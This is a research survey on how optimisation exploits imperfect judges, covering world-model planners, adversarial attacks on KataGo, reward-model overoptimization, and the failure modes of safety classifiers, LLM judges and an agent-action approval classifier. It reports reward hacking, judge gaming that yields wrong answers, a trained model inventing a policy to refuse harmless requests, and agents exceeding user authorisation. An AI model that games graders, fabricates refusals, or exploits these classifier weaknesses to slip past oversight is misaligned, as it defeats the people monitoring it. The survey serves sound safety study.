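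Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* therefore proposes learning a class that is simple but as narrow as possible. Suppose a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a class, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "all primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. A class containing only the four examples would be even narrower, but it would admit nothing new.

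The article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them need not exclude botulinum toxin. If the designers add an example poisoned with botulinum, the rule may still admit ricin, and if they then add one with ricin, it may still admit radioactive iodine. A narrow rule drawn around five safe burritos might exclude all three poisons even if nobody thought of them. A conservative planner would also use familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and would flag an unusual step for a person to check.

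Whether a plan counts as "familiar" depends on how the distance between plans is measured. The command with one added space that deletes a server's current data is almost identical in text to the approved command, so a permitted list based on wording might accept it. A network also might not learn a narrow enough class, because even the most robust image networks tested had categories that covered far more images than people would put in them. Arbital concedes that a powerful search might find a dangerous plan among those that count as conservative. It suggests treating a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative plan with the property the search is looking for, but it offers no working definition.

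Christiano (2016) doubts that narrow concepts need separate work. If a judge reliably rewards only real burritos, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will do well by using it. The judge would probably need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI it judges, and it could check as few as 1% of the burritos. Each check could then use 50 times as much computation as making a burrito, and total computation would rise by only half. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, asked whether this assumes a judge that nobody can tamper with and that can recognize every poison. Spot checks suit training better than filtering, since a filter that examines 1% of plans lets the other 99% through unexamined.

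*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes to make lists of forbidden actions more effective by having the AI generalize from them. After a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its owner forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. The robot should infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. With enough patches, an AI might even infer restrictions on very different subjects, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. But the inferred rule is another learned category with errors of its own, and the proposal acknowledges that the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

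The most general theoretical result on keeping an agent to familiar behaviour comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It describes an idealised agent that learns from a mentor and is pessimistic about what its actions might cause. With arbitrarily high probability, this agent avoids causing any unprecedented event of a chosen kind, even though nobody has told it which events are bad. It still performs at least as well as its mentor. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent being weak, but the construction is practical only when the agent considers a very simple set of possible worlds. Expectations are lower for methods that engineers could build sooner. *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* proposes letting an AI cause only permitted kinds of change. It predicts that this would help in the short to medium term, but expresses scepticism that it would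 keep working for much more capable systems.

### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier that must answer "permitted" or "forbidden" has to label every possible plan, including plans unlike any it has seen. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that being unable to abstain can leave a classifier vulnerable to attack. In the paper's model, an attacker can move an input's internal representation any distance, but only along a random direction. Against any classifier that can't abstain, the attack succeeds with a probability of almost one half on nearly every example in at least one class.

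The proof uses a ball in the representation space so large that all the examples lie close to its centre relative to its size. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball, so a long random step from an example of that class lands in another class about half the time, however well the training data were separated.

Their abstaining classifier gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker's random line has to pass within τ of an example from another class. With one such example 2τ from the input, this happens about 13% of the time in three dimensions, but less than once in 10³⁰ tries in 100 dimensions. High dimension therefore helps the defender here, although it helps the attacker in the geometric account. A smaller τ makes errors rarer but makes the classifier abstain more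 often.

The proof doesn't cover a planner that can choose its direction, and Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker free to move anywhere would always win. But a filter that approves only plans within τ of a known good one is also a permitted list. However hard the planner searches, the filter's safety depends on whether any harmful plan lies within τ of a known good one. The filter can refer every "don't know" to a person. If that person is no easier to fool than the filter, abstaining results only in delay and missed opportunities.

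### Limiting the search

A weaker search finds fewer errors in any kind of judge. One version, satisficing, accepts any plan that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the highest score. Turner objects that many bad plans might pass the threshold, including plans to build another, more dangerous AI.

Quantilizing gives a firmer guarantee. The system draws plans from some base distribution, such as plans that people would propose, and picks at random from the top-scoring share q. This makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If one in a million plans in the base distribution is a disaster, choosing from the top 1% raises the risk to at most 1 in 10,000, even if the grader gives every disaster its highest score.

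The difficulty is choosing the base distribution. If it contains only plans that people would propose, the system can't do much better than their best ideas, but if it covers all possible plans equally, Turner doubts that even the top-scoring share would consist mostly of plans that work. Restricting an agent to a few simple actions involves the same trade-off. Turner expects adversarial inputs to cause little trouble in that case, but to become a problem again once a single "action" can be three paragraphs of English.

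With a filter, designers can also limit how many plans the planner submits. If the filter misses one forbidden plan in 1,000, a planner allowed one attempt gets a forbidden plan through 0.1% of the time, and a planner allowed ten does so about 1% of the time. This protection disappears if the planner has a copy of the filter, because it can then test thousands of plans privately and submit only one that passes.

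## Experiments with systems that search over actions

Researchers can test whether a planner tends to choose plans that its grader misjudges by carrying out the plans and counting how many fail. Researchers already have a similar worry in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes programs that learn a model of their surroundings from a fixed set of recordings and then use that model to optimise their behaviour. Without safeguards, they learn to exploit situations that the recordings don't cover, where the model is inaccurate.

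### Planning longer and doing worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens within a single search for a plan. The paper's planners use a world model, a network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a state, and predicts which states will follow from given actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the state of that picture. The distance between these two states is the predicted cost.

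The main planner in the study uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions from a bell curve.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence ends, and calculate its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and fit a new bell curve to them.
4. Repeat with the new curve until there have been 30 iterations, then output the mean of the last curve as the plan.

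This loop never uses the real environment, which in these experiments is a simulator. Tian and colleagues therefore ran the current plan in the simulator after every iteration, recorded whether it reached the goal, and let the search continue as before.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. With a world model called DINO-WM, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 iterations of search, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the 30 iterations, the predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost, computed from the state the simulator actually reached, fell and then rose.

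CEM keeps sequences with a low predicted cost, both those that end near the goal and those that the model wrongly predicts will end there. After 10 iterations on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. After 20 iterations only 44% was, so by then the search was selecting mostly for the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that its final plan fails, among those its plan solved after at least one iteration. They measured this rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. It was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six. The seven with higher rates included all three world models and both planners in the study.

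The adversarial rate overstates the harm from searching too long. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems after at least one iteration, but no single iteration solved more than about 83. Stopping every search at the best iteration would still have left about a third of the 122 unsolved, compared with 52% for the final plans. The drop in success across all 148 problems, from 56% at the best iteration to 39% at the end, is a better measure of the harm from the extra iterations.

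### Why the model's own scores didn't help

One remedy is to detect adversarial plans and reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for doing this on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. The table shows how well each score separated plans that failed from plans that still succeeded. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Wall | Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) |
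|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other measures of novelty | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The search had already optimised the predicted ending to look like the goal, whether or not the plan would work. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is. This is a problem for the proposal to permit only familiar plans, at least if a system judges a plan's familiarity by its predicted outcome.

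Keeping the actions within the range of the training data raised the success rate of the final plan on Wall from 39% to 52%. On Cube, it lowered the success rate from 64% to 61% and left the adversarial rate at 16%. Without this limit, only 3% of the planned actions on Cube were out of range. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, so no limit on single actions could have excluded them.

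### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The actions in a plan have to fit the states that the world model predicts for them, so the two can be checked against each other. If the plan contains a large movement to the right but the predicted states show only a small one, at least one of the two must be wrong. An image optimised to fool a classifier has no second part that would allow such a check.

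For the round-trip check, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from two consecutive states, the reverse of what the world model does. They then compared the inferred actions with the planned ones and penalised any mismatch.

The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place. For example, three steps right and two left lead to the same place as one step right and four pauses. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. In a second navigation task, TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in this sum, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

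With the penalty, the planner minimises

ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r,

where ĉ is the predicted cost, r is the mean squared mismatch, σ is the spread of each over the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A working plan beats an adversarial one if the adversarial plan's extra mismatch, after weighting, outweighs its advantage in predicted cost. The check doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan, only to push enough of them down the ranking.

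The table gives results for all 13 combinations. MPPI, the other planner, is a related sampling method. Its adversarial rates are for an averaged plan, but its success rates are for a sampled plan.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
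| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
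| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised success for every planner with a high adversarial rate but lowered it in five of the six other combinations. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the rate first and using the check only where the rate is high. On Wall, the check also had a higher success rate than stopping CEM at its best iteration (56%) or penalising plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed (61%).

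But the check uses another learned model, and the search optimises against that model too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

Part of the failure on Wall came from faulty training labels. In the images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, while the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%, while the same training on the original labels barely helped. This explanation applies only to Wall, but CEM also lost 16% of the problems it had solved on Cube and 47% on Reacher, another robot-arm task.

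### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, combines a learned network with a search through future moves. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search examines a set number of positions, called visits, before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves and used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

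Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, which produced what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

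The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than learned to play well. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance.

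More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, a version they had put through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and a new program they had built around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.

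| Defence | Wins by attacks that already existed | Wins by a newly trained attack | Defender's visits against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the last adversary in the series | A few percent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained adversary | A few percent | 81% | 512 |
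| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All the new attacks in the table are variants of the cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack on the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

The defences did make attacks require more computation or succeed less reliably. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, but its training had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender's. These defences seem to be the latest published against the attack.

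Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules determine the true label, which is who won, and a more robust player doesn't have to give up accuracy. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks aren't the sole cause of the vulnerability, although the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the transformer program just short of superhuman. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that learns by playing itself always faces an opponent with the same weakness, so that weakness may never be exploited during training.

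### Rising scores and falling quality

Language models search over outputs instead of moves, and the grader is often a reward model trained on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system optimises such a grader too hard. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human ratings, which were too expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised outputs against a small model and tracked how the gold model scored them.

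They used two kinds of search. Best-of-n draws n answers from the original language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. The gains in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. α describes the early gain and β how quickly the grader's errors reduce it. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on searches with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so that increase in n raises d only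 from 2.4 to 3.2.

Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the output with the highest score would still have the highest expected true value, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a grader that overrates every output by the same amount. This grader still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The gold score falls when the overestimates are concentrated in the outputs that the search favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger.

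Methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

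σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve isn't very far above the average. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

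They then repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward models, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. According to the theory, the permitted divergence should rise by only about 2.3 when the number of comparisons increases tenfold.

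Retraining the reward model on new outputs doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combining the data from all rounds worked best, but a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method.

### When the gold standard is also a model

A gold model also has errors, and an optimised system may find them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models against the small judges. When the small judges gave a score immediately, their scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's fell, which is the usual pattern. Using larger training judges only delayed the fall.

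The gold score rose to a high level when the judges had learned to reason from the gold judge's own reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one model had learned to refuse a harmless request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge still scored such outputs highly after they rewrote its instructions to warn against this. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of real improvement unless someone inspects the outputs.

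Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics, rewarding answers accepted by a judge that did not see the correct solution. The table shows results for the smaller model after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before → after | Answers that were correct, before → after |
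|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Many of the accepted wrong answers were fluent. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Accuracy never rose noticeably before it fell, unlike in the curve that Gao and colleagues found. The judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training produced more of them. As a control, Wang rewarded answers that were actually correct. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so only the larger model's lack of progress was clearly caused by the judges.

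Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. But in two comparisons planned in advance, a larger lead of the judge over the model did not slow the exploitation. This result is suggestive at best, since there were only 12 pairings of judge and model, though it counts slightly against the hope that a grader need only be somewhat more capable than the system it judges.

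### Search, starting points and ground truth

The experiments differ in how the system searches, whether it starts from an ordinary plan, and whether the search ever meets the truth.

| Case | Search | Starting point | True results available to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model planner | 30 rounds of 300 candidates | None | None until it executes the plan |
| Go adversary | Training over many games | None; any legal move | The result of every game |
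| Best-of-n | One choice among n answers | The original model's answers | None |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Repeated updates | The original model, which it gradually leaves | None, unless people rate new outputs |

The number of candidates examined is a poor measure of how these searches compare in strength. CEM examined only 9,000 sequences per problem, but each round built on the errors selected in the previous one, whereas best-of-n selects only once. KL divergence from the original model is not a reliable basis for comparison either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of improvement or decline.

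More search can also help, depending on whether it looks ahead using exact rules or a learned model. KataGo uses the exact rules of Go, so a deeper search is more likely to reach the position where its ring of stones is lost. More iterations of CEM, which uses only the learned model, give it more chances to exploit the same mistakes.

Keeping a system near its starting point gave limited protection. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model produced, and its gold score still fell. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence from the starting point during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Liu and colleagues also found that such a penalty failed to prevent the decline.

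Seeing the real result of a plan made a larger difference. When the Wall planner could execute a plan, observe where it ended up and plan once more, CEM's success rose from 54% to 88% without the round-trip check. This version stopped each search after 10 iterations, before the decline sets in. Replanning is only possible if the first failure does no lasting damage. In Go, the attacker was the one that learned from real results. It trained on the outcome of every game against a fixed opponent, and each time the defenders retrained KataGo, the attacker trained again and found another way to win.

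## How reliable are learned safety classifiers and judges of model outputs?

The planners and Go adversaries were built to exploit whatever judged them, but learned classifiers also make decisions when nobody is searching for their errors, such as when they screen requests to a chatbot or compare two answers. If the non-robust features account carries over from photographs to text, these classifiers should rely partly on presentation, such as a neat layout or a calm tone, that usually accompanies the right answer. Changing the presentation without changing the content should then change the verdict.

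### Four kinds of classifier

Developers train a dedicated safety classifier for one task, such as detecting dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which checks both users' messages to its Claude models and the models' answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's version for its Gemini models, which uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text.

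People can also use a general language model as a judge by instructing it to decide which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is harmful. Reward models, described earlier, score answers. Action classifiers decide whether an agent, such as a program that writes and runs code, may carry out its next step.

All four kinds make two types of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* first set limits on false positives, such as 5% on a collection of single questions, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On 5,000 random conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

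Misses are harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful requests ordinary traffic contains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead reports how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts. This figure helps compare systems that faced similar testing, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through. The Gemini team tracked errors separately for short prompts, longer conversations and harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, since a good average can hide poor results on one type of input.

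### Reward models and the form of an answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores of ten leading reward models depend on the form of the questions and answers. They used RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, and altered its questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. These included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code.

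The clearest result came from an accident of formatting in the benchmark's mathematics questions, which all put the right answer in a box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, the reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The layout fits the definition of a non-robust feature, because it predicted the label perfectly on the original questions and anyone could reverse it. But the reward models must also have used the content, since a model that relied only on the layout would have scored close to zero after the swap.

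Both large and small reward models lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original questions was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. A standard benchmark ranking may therefore be a poor guide to which reward model would do best on differently worded answers.

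Wu and colleagues designed their changes without studying any particular reward model. Random noise rarely fools an image network, so reward models seem to have errors that are much easier to find by chance. But the changes weren't small. One scrambled two letters in half of all words, which makes a text unfamiliar as well as differently worded. The layout swap is better evidence that reward models rely on form, because both layouts were ordinary.

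They also tried a remedy similar to adversarial training. If R(x, y) is the score for answer y to question x, s is the human score and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, their reward model learned to minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))².

The second term penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently, and α, set to 10, controls the penalty's strength. The table shows accuracy on the original and altered questions.

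| Type of question | Ordinary training, original → altered | With the penalty, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

As with robust image networks, the model became more stable and lost some ordinary accuracy. On safety questions it did worse even on the altered versions, perhaps because the training data didn't cover them. On the harder chat questions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about as much as before (6.4 points, compared with 6.6), but all the other changes lowered it by an average of 8.9 points, down from 17.1. The penalty seems to have made the model less sensitive to surface details in general.

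### Tone, length and order

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with four judges based on general language models. A decision model answers a fixed question, such as which of two responses is better, by giving a probability for each option instead of writing text. One test used pairs of answers in which one answer had been rewritten with its substance unchanged. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. Kev-4B is a small decision model.

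| Judge | Better answer made angry | Better answer made fearful | Better answer made sad | Worse answer made longer | Worse answer given a fake book reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 40 | 14 | 7 | 99 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 | 18 | 21 | 94 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 9 | 18 | 21 | 97 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 14 | 22 | 31 | 97 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 9 | 29 | 42 | 97 | 69 |

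Rewriting the better answer in an unpleasant tone reversed most verdicts, and adding a fake reference changed about 30% of the general models' verdicts. A cheerful tone in the worse answer and extra length both had almost no effect. Two language models checked every rewrite against its original, and the results barely changed when Subramanian kept only the rewrites that passed both checks.

Some of the reversals caused by tone may not be mistakes. The judges' instructions put correctness first, but if both answers were correct, a person might reasonably prefer a calm one to a furious one. The check compared each rewrite with its original, not with the competing answer, so it doesn't show how many of the new verdicts were wrong. The reversals caused by fake references are clearer evidence of error, because an invented source doesn't improve an answer.

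The judges did respond to changes in substance. When faulty reasoning was added to the better answer, the general models switched away from it in 89% to 97% of cases, so they did not show the excessive invariance of a judge that ignores content.

The order of two answers can't affect which is better, so a verdict that changes when they are swapped is clearly an error. On JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can identify correct answers, the swap changed 38.6% of Kev-4B's verdicts, 29.3% of Haiku's and 9.7% of GPT-5.6's without reasoning. With reasoning, it changed only 1.4% of GPT-5.6's and 2.6% of Opus's. Reasoning nearly removed the effect of order but reduced the effect of tone much less.

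Length did matter in another benchmark, RM-Bench. Judges were 11 to 33 percentage points less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the right one was more elaborate. This may be because the answers in RM-Bench are harder to tell apart by content, so form influences the judges' verdicts more.

When Subramanian gave the decision models a reference solution and asked only whether an answer agreed with it, the RM-Bench gap shrank from 12.9 points to 0.1 for Jev and disappeared for Kev-4B. So the judges relied on elaborateness mainly when they had no easy way to check the answer, as the features account would predict. But giving a reference works only for questions with one right answer. On tasks that asked for exact instruction-following, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

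Resistance to text written to influence the judge also varied widely, from no reversed verdicts in one decision model to 49% in another.

### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

Researchers who test a model's safety try to get harmful outputs from it, and often use a language-model judge to decide whether they have succeeded. Earlier studies found that these judges agree well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) re-examines the judges on outputs from adversarial tests, using 6,642 human labels.

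The outputs came from four open models that received 100 harmful requests, either directly or through one of four attack methods. Having people label every output would have cost too much, so a first judge screened them all and people rated only the ones it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags in the sample were false alarms.

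The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy depended on several things:

- **Model:** On direct requests, one judge was right about 45% of the outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
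- **Attack:** For outputs from the same Llama model, the chance that another judge scored a harmful output above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. No change of threshold could have made that judge reliable.
- **Topic:** Accuracy varied considerably between requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average to 70%, but the study picked them because the judges had done well on them, so new outputs might give a lower figure.

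These figures don't apply to all outputs, because the sample leaves out every harmless output that the first judge classified correctly. Suppose the first judge flags 5% of outputs, and a second judge correctly classifies 57% of those and 99% of the rest. The second judge's overall accuracy would be about 97%. The sample also contains no harmful outputs that the first judge missed, so the audit can't measure how common those are.

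The judges tended to make the same mistakes. Each of the three judges' accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. It would have stayed above 50% if their errors had been independent. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. These shared errors resemble the way adversarial images transfer between networks that have learned similar features.

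Some of the shared errors may arise because the judges and the human labellers define harm differently. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave would not have worked. Judges that look for usable harmful information would disagree with the labellers on many of the same outputs, even without relying on a misleading pattern.

The audit attributes the errors to unfamiliar inputs, since the judges' developers had validated them on more typical outputs. That would fit the fourth account, in which training does little to determine a classifier's answers on inputs far from its training examples. But unusual text produced by attacks can't be the whole explanation, because direct requests, which involve no attack, were among the hardest cases for the Llama model.

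### How false alarms accumulate

Some safety tests draw many outputs for each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them. In the audit, one method made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent outputs is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among 10,000 harmless outputs is over 99.99%. An attack that samples 10,000 outputs per request can therefore appear to succeed on nearly every request, even if the model never produces anything harmful.

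In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this method appeared to be the most successful of those tested, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct, as in the labelled sample, and errors are independent, five flagged outputs have about a 70% chance of including a harmful one. The errors may not be independent, because outputs for the same request could all fool the judge for the same reason.

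These false alarms can accumulate whenever a judge sometimes makes mistakes and a procedure keeps whatever it flags, so none of the four accounts is needed to explain them. In the audit, neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently during the attacks, unlike in the reward-model overoptimization described earlier, where the score kept rising as the search went on.

### Classifiers that approve actions

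Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that answers these requests in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence its decision with a misleading explanation. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one then reconsiders the blocked actions.

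Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. Adding the slower check cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

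In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent overwrites the code's history. Words of approval usually accompany authorised actions but don't determine whether a particular action is authorised, so they look like a non-robust feature. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing the words alone.

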